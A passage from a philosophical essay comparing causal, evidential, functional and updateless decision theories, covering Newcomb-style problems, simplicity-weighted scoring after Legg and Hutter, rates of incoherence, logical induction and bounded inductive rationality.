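The objection to CDT holds however broadly or narrowly we define "behaviour". In Adversarial Offer, the seller forecasts only which box the buyer will buy, if any, and anyone who buys a box loses 25 cents on average as long as the seller forecasts everyone equally well. The epistemic standard does not help the buyer either. It would stop us from comparing him with a follower of EDT who walks away, since she has different beliefs about the boxes. But we can show that he lost money without that comparison, because he could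 have walked away at no cost and knew this.

The charge against EDT depends more on how broadly we define behaviour. In XOR Blackmail, whether the homeowner gets the blackmailer's letter depends on what she would do if she got it, so the charge requires us to count her policy. A critic who counts only acts would have to compare people who already hold the letter, and among them those who pay are better off. The same choice decides whether FDT's followers gain in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem and whether UDT's gain in counterfactual mugging. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore have a reason to count policies, but defenders of EDT or CDT do not share it.

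Even so, FDT can do worse than miss a profit. Schwarz describes a man deciding whether to have children. He knows that having them would make him miserable, and he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So FDT tells him to have children. A CDT follower with the same father would decline and live happily. Neither man's choice can affect whether he was born, and each ends up happy or miserable depending on what he does, so the problem is fair even if we count only acts.

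The man who follows FDT could have kept his happiness without giving anything up, so this is a voluntary loss in a fair problem if we count from the moment he chooses. His defenders would count from before his father chose, when a theory that recommends having children made it more likely that he would be born.

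## Weighting decision problems by how likely they are

Every theory loses to some rival even in fair problems, so a critic might judge a theory by how well it does overall instead of whether it ever loses. Seat belts occasionally trap people in burning cars, but people still wear them because such accidents are rare and belts help in most others. Similarly, perhaps we shouldn't reject a decision theory for losing in problems that hardly ever arise.

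To make this exact, give each decision problem P a weight *w*(P), so that all the weights add up to 1. The weight might be the probability that someone who is choosing a theory will meet P. Let *U*(T, P) be the average payoff that followers of theory T get in P. The score of T is the sum, over all problems, of weight times payoff:

*S*(T) = Σ *w*(P) × *U*(T, P)

If a theory's followers make $10 in a problem with weight 0.9 and lose $50 in one with weight 0.1, the theory scores $9 − $5 = $4. The critic prefers the theory with the higher score, so he needs a way to choose the weights.

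### Why equal weights decide nothing

A result about search algorithms suggests that giving every decision problem the same weight would make all theories tie. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) considered algorithms that look for the best value of an unknown function by checking one point at a time, using what they have found so far to decide where to look next. They proved that any two such algorithms do equally well on average over all possible functions. For example, when the aim is to find a high value, an algorithm that moves uphill does no better on average than one that moves downhill.

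Suppose a function assigns 0 or 1 to each of three points, so there are eight possible functions. An algorithm that checks the first point and finds a 1 rules out four of them. Of the remaining four, two have a 1 at the second point and two have a 0, and the same is true of the third point. The first result therefore doesn't help the algorithm choose where to look next. Algorithms that do well in practice do so because they exploit structure in real functions.

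Unlike a search algorithm, someone following a decision theory usually knows the payoffs. If every problem listed its payoffs accurately, picking the larger sum would beat picking the smaller one, even if all problems had equal weight. Theories tie only if we also include problems in which the agent has been misled, or in which a predictor pays people for the theory they follow. A comment under *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a forum post defending FDT, describes an agent who is told that option A pays $10 and option B nothing, when the reverse is true. Followers of CDT, EDT and FDT all take A and get nothing, while "Bad Decision Theory", which always does the opposite of CDT, gets $10. If the true and false versions of this offer have equal weight, Bad Decision Theory and CDT both average $5.

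The post's advice is that "when you run into a no-free-lunch theorem, you need a prior". The critic also needs a reason for his prior. Wolpert and Macready showed that algorithms again perform equally well if we average over all the ways of weighting the functions. So knowing that some problems are more common than others is not enough to choose an algorithm. We have to know which problems are common and choose an algorithm that suits them.

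### Weighting by simplicity

We can choose the weights without surveying the world by favouring simple problems. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter did this in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which proposed a measure of how well any agent, human or machine, achieves goals in a wide range of environments. The agent sends actions to an environment, which returns observations and rewards. The agent's total reward in any one environment can't exceed 1. Since there are infinitely many environments, they can't all have the same positive weight.

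Legg and Hutter define the complexity *K* of an environment as the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed general-purpose computer, the reference machine. The environment's weight is 2<sup>−*K*</sup>, so each extra bit halves it. If *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, then the agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2<sup>−*K*(μ)</sup> × *V*(π, μ)

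This has the same form as the score *S*(T). The limit on rewards keeps the sum finite and prevents any single environment from dominating the others. If payoffs were in dollars and had no limit, a problem with enormous stakes could determine the ranking no matter how small its weight.

Legg and Hutter justify the weights with Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Asked how the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 continues, most people answer 10. A complicated polynomial also fits these numbers but gives 58 next. We would not think someone clever for expecting 58.

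Legg and Hutter accept that a good reasoner can lose in an unusual environment. In their example, a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or No?" about each. A player gets the note only if she says "Yes". After a few rounds, an intelligent player says "Yes" every time. She does not know that the questioner will shoot anyone who says "Yes" in the thirteenth round. A dim player who has not noticed the pattern might say "No" and survive, but only by luck. Legg and Hutter therefore want a measure that favours sensible reasoning on average.

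*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their attempt to link intelligence to good decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects their use of Occam's razor to justify the weights. A hypothesis may be more plausible if it has a short description, but an agent won't necessarily meet a decision problem more often because it is easy to describe.

The measure also leaves out many of the problems on which decision theories disagree. In Legg and Hutter's framework, the environment can respond to the agent's past actions but not to her future ones. An environment could imitate Newcomb's problem by deciding what is in the opaque box only after she has chosen. It could not do this when both boxes are transparent, because she sees the million before she chooses. So a critic who wants to compare CDT with FDT can use the simplicity weights but needs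 a different list of problems.

### A worked comparison of FDT and CDT

*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* supplies such a list. It includes Newcomb's problem and Newcomb's Revenge, in which the predictor fills the opaque box only for people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. It adds a mirror image of the Revenge called Newcomb's Apology, where the predictor fills the box only for people who would take one box in Newcomb's problem. As in the Revenge, everyone takes both boxes in the Apology. If the predictors never make mistakes, the payoffs are these:

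| Problem | Weight | Follower of FDT | Follower of CDT | FDT's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | *n* | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $999,000 |
| Newcomb's Revenge | *r* | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | −$1,000,000 |
| Newcomb's Apology | *a* | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

Multiplying each lead by its weight and adding them up gives FDT's lead in the total score:

999,000*n* − 1,000,000*r* + 1,000,000*a*

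This is positive exactly when *r* − *a* < 0.999*n*. FDT therefore leads unless the Revenge outweighs the Apology by at least 0.999 times the weight of Newcomb's problem. Suppose Newcomb's problem and the Apology each have a weight of 1%, the Revenge has 2%, and the rest goes to problems where the theories do equally well. CDT then leads by $10. If the Revenge's weight is 1.5% instead, FDT leads by $4,990.

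A simple argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers do better in expectation because the difference between them and two-boxers matters only in Newcomb's problem. Schwarz rejects this because the difference also matters in the Revenge. If we apply the formula to only those two problems and weight them equally, CDT leads slightly. FDT's lead therefore depends on which other problems we include.

The table also assumes that CDT's followers take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and another comment under the post questions this. If the predictor simulates the player, and the simulated player has the same evidence as the real one, a follower of CDT should think that she might be the simulation. If she is, her choice causes the box to be full or empty. Suppose she assigns probability *s* to being the simulation and cares about the real player's winnings as if they were her own. Taking one box gains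 $1,000,000 with probability *s* and costs $1,000 with probability 1 − *s*, so she takes one box if *s* is above about 0.1%. She then wins as much as a follower of FDT in all three problems. The figures for CDT therefore hold only if she is almost sure that she is not a simulation, perhaps because the predictor uses some other method.

### Whether the odd problems cancel out

The post suggests that the Revenge and the Apology are "in some sense symmetrical" and should have the same weight. It treats unfair problems the same way, pairing a predictor who gives a million dollars to every follower of CDT with one who gives it to every follower of FDT. If the problems in each pair have equal weight, they cancel out, and FDT wins by 999,000*n*.

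The descriptions of the Revenge and the Apology differ only in which choice the predictor rewards. But under simplicity weights, similar lengths do not guarantee similar weights, because a program that is one bit shorter has twice the weight. FDT can win even if the two weights differ. Describing the Revenge requires describing Newcomb's problem and then adding something. If this takes at least one extra bit, then *r* is at most half of *n*, so *r* − *a* is below 0.999*n* whatever *a* is. This assumes that the reference machine has no shortcut for describing the Revenge.

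If the weights are meant to reflect how often people meet each problem, we learn very little from two problems having similar descriptions. Parents who reward honesty are as easy to describe as parents who reward lying, but they are much more common. To compare the Revenge with the Apology, we would have to ask who rewards people in one dealing for what they would do in another. A lender who favours applicants with a record of repaying informal debts is doing something like the Apology. A trading firm that hires only people who would never leave $1,000 on a table is doing something like the Revenge. The lender seems more familiar, which helps FDT, but this is a judgment about the world and does not follow from the symmetry between the two descriptions.

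Some problems have no mirror image that would cancel them. In Omega's game with one simulation, he fills the opaque box only if the simulated agent takes just that box. If he simulates a follower of FDT, FDT's followers end up $1,000 behind CDT's, as TDT's did. If he simulates a follower of CDT instead, that agent takes both boxes, so the opaque box is empty. Followers of both theories then get $1,000, which doesn't offset FDT's loss in the first game.

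CDT's lead of $1,000 is small, but it grows to $999,000 if Omega puts $999,000 in the transparent box, and the game that simulates a follower of CDT is still a tie. CDT's lead then equals FDT's lead in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, so the two leads cancel out if the two problems have the same weight. A defender of FDT can reply that Omega's game is much less likely, but this reply depends on a claim about how often each problem occurs.

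A similar asymmetry helps FDT. Suppose a predictor reverses the rule in Newcomb's problem and fills the opaque box only if he expects the player to take both boxes in the game she is now playing. Followers of FDT and followers of CDT both take both boxes and get $1,001,000. FDT's followers do well under either rule because they change their choice when the rule changes. So reversing Newcomb's problem does not produce a case that cancels FDT's lead in the original.

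### How far the ranking depends on the prior

Legg and Hutter acknowledged in *Universal Intelligence* that a different reference machine could change how their measure ranks agents. They expected the effect to be small for highly capable agents, as long as the machine was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the effect can be arbitrarily large.

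Their results concern AIXI, an ideal agent that uses the simplicity weights as its initial probabilities and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. If the agent only had to make predictions, it could safely use any reference machine, because changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of errors. Acting is different because an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. If its initial probabilities lead it never to try an action, it may never discover that they were wrong.

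Leike and Hutter exploit this by constructing what they call a dogmatic prior:

1. Choose any policy that a computer could follow, such as always doing nothing.
2. Describe an environment that behaves like the ordinary mixture of environments as long as the agent follows the policy. If the agent ever departs from it, the environment gives no reward from then on.
3. Give this environment a weight of ½ and the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small number.

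The agent is now almost certain that departing from the policy would be disastrous. On a scale from 0 to 1, it values departing at less than ε, so it will obey as long as it expects more than ε from obeying. Obeying never gives it evidence against this belief, because the threatening environment looks just like the ordinary mixture as long as it obeys. Suppose the task is to predict a sequence of binary digits and the policy gets every third digit right. AIXI with this prior will follow the policy and be right a third of the time, although random guessing would be right about half the time.

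An AIXI built on one prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when measured by another. Any computable policy, including doing nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum under a suitably chosen prior. The same thing happens on a small scale when we compare FDT with CDT, where enough weight on the Revenge puts CDT first.

Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal if we allow all computable environments. This means that no rival does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one, so a critic cannot use this test to reject a theory without weighting the problems. For any policy and a rival that acts differently in some situation, there is an environment that leads both to that situation, then gives the maximum reward forever to an agent that does what the policy says and nothing to any other agent. The rival does worse there. This environment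 responds only to what the agent does, so restricting the test to fair problems would not help.

One could object that dogmatic priors are artificial and that a reasonable critic would not use one. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines behind their constructions are unnatural, but no one has a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. We could require that the machine and some standard machine be able to imitate each other with short programs, but then we would have to choose the standard machine. They also report that Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they imitate each other, but failed because the distribution he was looking for does not exist.

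A critic can avoid some of this trouble by drawing on evidence. He can watch many people who choose in different ways, while an agent that always follows the same policy sees only the results of that policy. Leike and Hutter also mention a class of environments in which an agent can always recover from its mistakes. An agent that looks far enough ahead eventually does as well as possible in these environments, whatever its prior. But neither point helps much with problems that nobody has met.

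### When scores in different problems cannot be added

So far, we have multiplied each theory's fixed payoff in a problem by that problem's weight. This method fails when a predictor in one problem responds to choices made in another. The discussion under *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* illustrates this with two games. Mini Newcomb is Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and $1,000 in the opaque one. Bloody Revenge has $1 million in the transparent box and $1 billion in the opaque one, but only for people who would take both boxes in Mini Newcomb.

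If Mini Newcomb were the only game, a follower of FDT would take one box and get $1,000. Suppose instead that she faces Bloody Revenge with probability *p* and Mini Newcomb otherwise. Taking one box in Mini Newcomb gains her $999 with probability 1 − *p* and costs her $1 billion with probability *p*. She should therefore take both boxes in Mini Newcomb if *p* is above about one in a million. So what a follower of FDT gets in Mini Newcomb depends on how likely Bloody Revenge is.

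We could fix the list of problems and their weights before telling each theory's followers what they are. The list then becomes one larger problem, like the one in which a demon tosses a coin between Newcomb's problem and the Revenge. A follower of FDT who knows *n*, *r* and *a* takes one box in Newcomb's problem if *r* − *a* < 0.999*n*, the same condition as before. Otherwise she takes both boxes and gets the payoffs in the CDT column. With this information, FDT does at least as well as CDT on this list.

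### Whether the test favours updateless theories by construction

This result is less impressive than it looks. UDT tells an agent to choose the policy with the highest expected value under her prior, and the weighted score is a policy's expected value with the weights as the prior. If the agent's prior matches the weights, and payoffs depend only on her policy, no other theory can score higher than UDT. *Universal Intelligence* has the same feature. Legg and Hutter derived their measure from a ranking that Hutter had built around AIXI, so AIXI comes first by definition.

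A causal decision theorist can therefore say that the test assumes what UDT's defenders need to prove. Another commenter on the post says, much as Schwarz does in his remark about the engineer's question, that CDT is about single acts while FDT and UDT are about procedures. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, an online essay, quotes someone who changed his mind about Newcomb's problem when he stopped asking which decision would pay best at the time and started asking which decision theory would lead to the greatest payoff. The weighted score is relevant only to the second of these questions.

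Others in the discussion find it strange to call a procedure better if it leaves its followers poorer or dead. They say nearly everyone agrees on which outcomes are good, even when people disagree about which choices are rational. But that agreement doesn't settle whether to compare the outcomes of single choices or of policies, which is where the two ways of judging Donald's response to blackmail differed.

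The weighted score can be useful to someone who has already decided to judge policies, even though UDT maximizes it by definition. It can rank EDT against CDT, since neither maximizes it by definition. It can also count against followers of UDT whose priors are wrong. Suppose a follower of UDT thinks that 5% of the strangers who tell her Omega's story about a coin are honest, when in fact only 1% are. Since she pays whenever she thinks more than about 2% are honest, she pays them all and loses an average of $49.50 each time, while someone who always refuses loses nothing.

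### Rare problems and the people who create them

Weighting problems by how often they arise lets us quantify the defence of CDT that Newcomb's predictor is too rare to matter. If someone has a one-in-a-billion chance of meeting him, FDT's $999,000 advantage over CDT has an expected value of about a tenth of a cent to her, so she might keep using CDT even if she thinks one-boxing is rational.

Schwarz also thinks that Newcomb's problem practically never arises in worlds like ours. He accepts that blackmail and prisoner's dilemmas are common, but he would handle them by changing what the agent wants. Suppose Twinky and her clone each face one year in prison if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten years. A selfish follower of CDT confesses. If Twinky cares about her clone's sentence as much as her own, staying silent is never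 worse for her, and it is better if her clone stays silent too. Similarly, a proud man who would rather be ruined than give in to a blackmailer can follow CDT and refuse to pay. Schwarz would therefore build a follower of CDT who cares about other people. On this view, we score a theory together with its followers' preferences, and we may not be able to score the theory alone.

*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* replies that problems like Newcomb's are common. In Parfit's Hitchhiker, a man is dying of thirst in the desert, and a driver will take him to town only if she thinks he will pay her when they arrive. Followers of CDT and EDT would keep their money once in town, so a driver who can predict this leaves them to die. A follower of FDT would pay, so he gets a lift. The post compares this to everyday arrangements such as hiring someone only if you think he won't slack off. If such cases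 have a lot of weight, FDT's advantage could be large.

It is unclear whether FDT recommends paying when the driver is an ordinary person. One commenter argues that such a driver relies on cues like facial expressions and does not run the hitchhiker's decision procedure, so FDT gives the hitchhiker no reason to pay. MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) makes a related objection, that FDT fails to one-box in most instances of Newcomb's problem. If that is right, the $1,000,000 in FDT's column is too high for most of the predictors a person might meet. The post's reply is that people constantly reveal what rules they follow, and that FDT's inventors had in mind AI systems that could read each other's source code. The weights may therefore differ for a person and a computer program that follow the same theory.

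Oesterheld and Conitzer answer the defence that such problems are rare by pointing out that sellers have a reason to look for followers of CDT. Newcomb's predictor gives away a fortune, so it is unsurprising that nobody has met one. But Adversarial Offer would stop being rare if many people followed CDT, because sellers would profit from offering it.

A seller would not need to predict these buyers very well. Suppose she correctly predicts which box a buyer will take with probability ½ + ε, and puts *X* dollars in the box she expects him to leave. The buyer always thinks at least one box is at least 50% likely to be full, so he buys if *X* is more than $2. The box he buys is full with probability ½ − ε, so she profits on average if *X* is below 2/(1 − 2ε). If she is right 55% of the time, she profits on average with any amount between $2 and about $2.22. With $2.10 in the box, she makes an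 average of 5.5 cents per sale.

Most people are at least that predictable in games where predictability costs them money. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors against human visitors. By October 2020, it had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61% more often than it lost. A seller who has the source code of a computer program that makes no random choices can predict it perfectly.

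The weights in the score therefore depend partly on which theories people follow. Suppose a seller in the original Adversarial Offer has to spend a cent to approach each customer and cannot tell who follows CDT. She makes 25 cents from each follower of CDT and nothing from anyone else, so she profits only if more than 4% of people follow CDT. A lone follower of CDT in a population of evidentialists would probably never receive the offer, but he would be safe only while few others followed CDT and sellers could not recognize him.

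Exploiters have the same kind of reason to look for followers of other theories. The blackmailer in XOR Blackmail profits by writing to followers of EDT whose houses are sound, and a dishonest mugger profits from followers of UDT. People can also create problems out of spite. Schwarz notes that an engineer who expected someone to punish followers of FDT would be wise not to build an agent that follows it.

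If the weights reflect the incentives of the people who set up problems, then Newcomb's problem, the Revenge and the Apology should count for very little, because each costs its organizer up to a million dollars per player. The sums that dominated the comparison of FDT and CDT would almost disappear from the score, which would then consist mostly of the smaller amounts that an exploiter can take from each theory's followers, multiplied by how often he can take them.

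## Comparing how much each theory loses

An exploiter takes $1,000 from a homeowner who follows EDT and an average of 25 cents from a buyer who follows CDT. These amounts depend on prices chosen for the examples, so they don't show that EDT is four thousand times worse than CDT. A seller who charged $10,000 for a box and put $30,000 in it would make an average of $2,500 from the same buyer. To compare the theories by their followers' losses, a critic has to divide each loss by some measure of the size of the bet.

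### Rates of incoherence

Statisticians faced the same difficulty with Dutch books. A Dutch book shows that someone's degrees of belief are incoherent, meaning they break the axioms of probability, but it doesn't distinguish a small rounding error from chaotic beliefs. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002) proposed a way to tell them apart in *Measures of incoherence*.

Suppose an agent has a price for each of several bets, and an exploiter chooses how many of each to make with her. Let *G* be the total amount she is certain to lose, and let *N* be a measure of the bets' size. Her rate of incoherence is the highest *G*/*N* that the exploiter can reach by varying the number of each bet. Doubling every bet doubles both *G* and *N*, so the rate stays the same.

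For example, a woman thinks it 60% likely that it will rain tomorrow and 60% likely that it will stay dry. She will pay 60 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for one that returns $1 if it doesn't. If she buys one of each, she spends $1.20 and gets back $1, so she loses 20 cents. The exploiter does best by selling her equal numbers of the two tickets. If he sold her three rain tickets for every two dry ones, she would break even when it rained.

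Schervish and colleagues consider three ways of measuring the size of a single bet: its face value, the most the agent could lose on it, and the most the exploiter could lose on it. To measure several bets together, they either add up the sizes or take the largest. This gives the woman six different rates:

| Size of each bet | Rate if we add the sizes | Rate if we take the largest |
|---|---|---|
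| Face value ($1.00) | 10% | 20% |
| The most she could lose ($0.60) | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| The most the exploiter could lose ($0.40) | 25% | 50% |

The choice of measure matters because different measures can rank people in different orders. Compare the woman with a man who sells $1 tickets on all three horses in a race for 25 cents each. He collects 75 cents and has to pay out $1, so he loses 25 cents. Dividing his loss by the total face value of the tickets gives a rate of 8.3%, which is lower than her 10%. Dividing it by the sum of the most the exploiter could lose on each ticket gives 33.3%, which is higher than her 25%.

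Dividing the loss by the most a person could lose on the deal gives a rate of 100% both for someone who pays $1.01 for a dollar bill and for someone who pays $5. Dividing by face value gives 1% and 400%, which seems more sensible. Schervish and colleagues kept all three measures. They think face value has better mathematical properties on balance, but they found no practical interpretation for it, whereas the other two divisors are the sums that a cautious party would want on deposit before accepting a bet.

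*A Rate of Incoherence Applied to Fixed‐Level Testing* (2002) aims to distinguish slightly incoherent procedures from grossly incoherent ones. One procedure it examines is testing every hypothesis at the 5% significance level, however precise the data. Suppose a quantity is either 0 or 1, and a statistician uses the best 5% test of whether it is 0. If her measurement has a standard deviation of 1, this is the right test for someone who thought beforehand that 0 was 76% likely. If the standard deviation is 2, it is the right test for someone who thought 0 was 67% likely. By using it in both cases, she acts as if she held both opinions. An exploiter can use the difference to guarantee that she loses, and her rate of incoherence is 8.3% if we divide the guaranteed loss by the total she could lose.

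### Using the rates to grade people

Nobody's beliefs are perfectly coherent, so a theory of rationality that only separates coherent people from incoherent ones is of little use. In *Unsettled Thoughts*, Julia Staffel argues that rationality comes in degrees, and she uses measures like these to explain why it is better to be less incoherent. An incoherent person can always adjust her beliefs in a way that makes them more accurate whatever turns out to be true and also reduces how much an exploiter can take from her. Staffel (2021) applies the idea to learning in *Updating incoherent credences*, arguing that someone who is already incoherent should avoid any plan for changing her beliefs that would increase her possible sure loss.

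Konek objects in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* that a lower rate of loss doesn't mean better decisions. In his example, Joshua knows that a coin lands heads 20% of the time, so he rightly thinks heads 20% likely, but he also thinks tails 20% likely. An exploiter can buy a $1 ticket on each outcome from him for 20 cents apiece. Joshua collects 40 cents and pays out $1, so he loses 60 cents, or 30% of the total face value. The nearest coherent beliefs give heads and tails 50% each, and his rate of loss falls steadily as he moves towards them.

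Suppose he has to choose between two gambles. The first pays 3 on heads and 4 on tails. The second loses 1 on heads and pays 6 on tails. If he relies on his 20% for heads, he picks the second, which is worth 4.6 on average. If he has moved to 50%, he picks the first, which is worth only 3.8 at the original 20%. The move has made him safe from Dutch books but worse at choosing between these gambles. Konek points out that conspiracy theorists and expert forecasters may both be perfectly coherent, though the forecasters' beliefs are much better guides to action. He thinks Staffel's general approach can survive if she replaces the rate of loss with a measure of how well beliefs guide choices.

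The same objection applies to ranking decision theories by their losses alone. A person who refuses every offer has a loss rate of zero, but she also turns down every good bargain. Babic argues separately that comparisons among incoherent people are unduly sensitive to luck, because learning something new can leave a person less coherent.

### How accurate the exploiter must be

Schervish and colleagues' definition needs to be changed to work for decision theories. A follower of CDT can have coherent beliefs and still buy a box in Adversarial Offer, where he loses money on average but not with certainty. So *G* has to become an expected loss, calculated with probabilities that the agent accepts. This is possible because the buyer and the seller agree on how accurate the seller's predictions are.

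If her edge over chance is ε, so that she is right with probability ½ + ε, and the prize is *X* dollars, then on each dollar he pays he loses an average of

1 − *X*(½ − ε)

dollars. As *X* falls towards $2, below which she can't count on a sale, his loss approaches 1 − 2(½ − ε) = 2ε. If *X* is $3, his loss is 3ε − ½, which is positive only if ε is above one sixth. The original seller must therefore be right more than two thirds of the time to make money, while a seller who offers a prize just above $2 profits from any edge at all, though a small edge brings her very little.

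For a fair comparison with EDT, the blackmailer in XOR Blackmail should be fallible too. Suppose he knows whether the house has termites but predicts the homeowner's response with only limited accuracy. She knows how accurate he is, and before the letter arrives she thinks it 1% likely that she has termites. If he is right 75% of the time, then given the letter, termites are 0.3% likely if she pays and 2.9% likely if she refuses. With $1,000,000 of damage at issue, this difference is worth about $26,000, so by EDT she should pay any demand smaller than that. The figures for other levels of accuracy are as follows:

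| Accuracy of the prediction | CDT buyer's average result on a $1 box, $3 prize | The same, prize just above $2 | Most an EDT homeowner will pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51.3% | Gains 46 cents | Loses 2.6 cents | About $1,000 |
| 66.7% | Breaks even | Loses 33 cents | About $15,000 |
| 75% | Loses 25 cents | Loses 50 cents | About $26,000 |
| 99% | Loses 97 cents | Loses 98 cents | About $500,000 |

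An exploiter who predicts barely better than chance can take almost nothing from a follower of CDT, who usually gets close to his money's worth. The homeowner gets nothing for her payment, however accurate the blackmailer is. A blackmailer who is right 51.3% of the time can still collect the full $1,000 that Soares and Levinstein's blackmailer demands, and one who predicted perfectly could collect up to $1,000,000.

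Oesterheld and Conitzer cite a rock-paper-scissors program that reportedly won about 62% of its rounds against human visitors, leaving out draws. A seller who predicted a buyer's choice of box with that accuracy could make up to 23 cents on each dollar, but with the $3 prize she would lose about 15 cents per sale. The comparison is rough, because the program has to anticipate one of three moves and its visitors may not have been trying very hard.

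### How the ranking changes with the denominator

A critic can divide these losses by several quantities. The table uses the original figures for Adversarial Offer and XOR Blackmail. The last column covers a follower of UDT who gives $100 to a mugger who falsely claims he would have paid her $10,000 if the coin had landed heads.

| Loss divided by | CDT buyer | EDT homeowner | UDT follower |
|---|---|---|---|
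| The money handed over | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| The largest sum at issue | 8.3% of $3 | 0.1% of $1,000,000 | 1% of $10,000 |
| The most the exploiter could lose | 12.5% of $2 | No limit | No limit |
| The number of encounters | $0.25 | $1,000 | $100 |

CDT does best if we divide the loss by the money handed over and worst if we divide by the largest sum at issue. EDT does best by the largest sum at issue and worst per encounter. Multiplying the box prices by 10,000 would make CDT worst per encounter without changing the other rows. Apart from a stamp or a few minutes' conversation, the blackmailer and the mugger risk nothing, so dividing by what they risk gives no finite figure.

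Dividing by the largest sum at issue has a further drawback, because a liar can make that sum as large as he likes. If the mugger claims that he would have paid $1,000,000 instead of $10,000, the victim's $100 loss falls from 1% of the sum at issue to 0.01%. Yet she is in a worse position, because she will now pay if she thinks there is more than about a 0.02% chance that he is honest, whereas before the chance had to be more than about 2%.

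Some of these denominators are useful for practical questions. An exploiter with limited savings wants to know his return on the money he puts at risk, and a shopper with a fixed budget wants to know what share of her spending she wastes. Someone building a trading program needs the loss per encounter and the number of encounters, which together give the program's total losses. But a philosopher's question about which theory is correct doesn't determine which denominator to use.

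### Losses that stop and losses that go on

A rate for a single encounter also doesn't show whether the loss will recur. Someone who loses $1,000 once and learns to avoid it has lost less in the long run than someone who loses a cent a day forever. In Adversarial Offer, experience doesn't help an orthodox follower of CDT, because he already accepts that the seller is right 75% of the time. Even after a hundred empty boxes, he reasons as before and buys again, so his total loss grows without limit.

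In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) based a test for beliefs about mathematics on the difference between limited and unlimited losses. The ordinary Dutch book test is too strict for such beliefs. The axioms of probability require anyone who is sure that 1 + 1 = 2 to be equally sure of every other truth of arithmetic, including whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. No one who has to work things out can satisfy this, so everyone fails the test. In *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019) suggested using rates of incoherence as a guide for such uncertainties. Garrabrant and colleagues instead restricted who counts as an exploiter.

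"Logical Induction" treats a reasoner's probabilities as market prices. A share in a mathematical statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. If the reasoner thinks the statement is 30% likely, traders may buy shares from her or sell them to her at 30 cents. Each day she may revise her prices, and a slow process of proof settles a few more statements. A trader exploits her if his possible losses never exceed some fixed limit but his possible gains have no limit, when his shares are valued under every possibility that the proofs so far leave open. The reasoner passes the test, and is called a *logical inductor*, if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy exploits her. A strategy is efficiently computable if its computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

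Suppose a reasoner forever priced the statement "this digit of π is a 7" at 20 cents for each new digit. About one digit in ten appears to be a 7, so a trader could sell her a share in one digit, wait for someone to compute it, then sell her a share in the next. He would gain 10 cents each time on average and never risk much at once. As *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains, a clever trader can exploit any efficiently identifiable pattern that the prices don't reflect, so a logical inductor must eventually learn all such patterns.

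Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can pass this test. Each day, the program combines the traders it has considered so far into one and looks for prices at which the combined trader would not trade. Such prices exist because the rules require a trader's orders to change smoothly as prices change. Without this rule, a trader could profit from the statement "the price of this statement is below 50 cents today" by buying at any price below 50 cents and selling at any other. Every price would then be wrong, much as every recommendation is wrong in a diagonal problem.

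A logical inductor can pass the test and still lose a lot. A trader may take a billion dollars from it as long as the trader's total winnings are bounded, and the proof gives only poor bounds on how long the inductor takes to learn. A trader who needs more computing time than the rule allows may exploit it forever. The test also applies only to beliefs, and Garrabrant and colleagues say that their algorithm does not make decisions. A CDT agent could have the beliefs of a logical inductor and still buy a box in Adversarial Offer, because the agent's beliefs about the seller are already correct.

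### A test for agents who learn to choose

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, proposed a test that does apply to choices. An agent faces an endless series of decision problems. In each one, she picks an option, estimates the reward it will bring on a scale from 0 to 1, and then receives the actual reward. She also considers a list of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option in every problem and promises a certain reward for taking it. She passes the test if she meets two conditions:

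1. Her estimates are not higher than her actual rewards on average, in the long run.
2. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than she expects, she keeps trying its advice, and the rewards fall further and further short of its promises in total.

She may ignore an attractive promise only if she has tested it repeatedly and it has fallen short.

Oesterheld and colleagues apply this to a simplified Adversarial Offer. The safe option always pays ½. The other pays 1 if the agent's own program picks the safe option in this problem, and 0 otherwise. No one who knows what each option would pay can choose optimally here, because the option she doesn't take is always better. But a learner who faces the problem repeatedly can still do well. The hypothesis "take the safe option and get ½" is right whenever she tests it, so she can expect less than ½ only finitely many times. Since her estimates can't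 stay above her rewards, she must earn at least ½ on average in the long run. The other option pays 0 whenever she takes it, so she must eventually take the safe option almost every time.

The learning agent avoids CDT's mistake because she learns only from the rewards she receives. A follower of CDT also counts the money in the box he leaves behind, which he never receives. Oesterheld and colleagues prove more generally that if some option always guarantees a certain reward, the agent learns to get at least that much on average. So if she can always refuse an exploiter's offers for free, the exploiter can't keep making an average profit from her forever.

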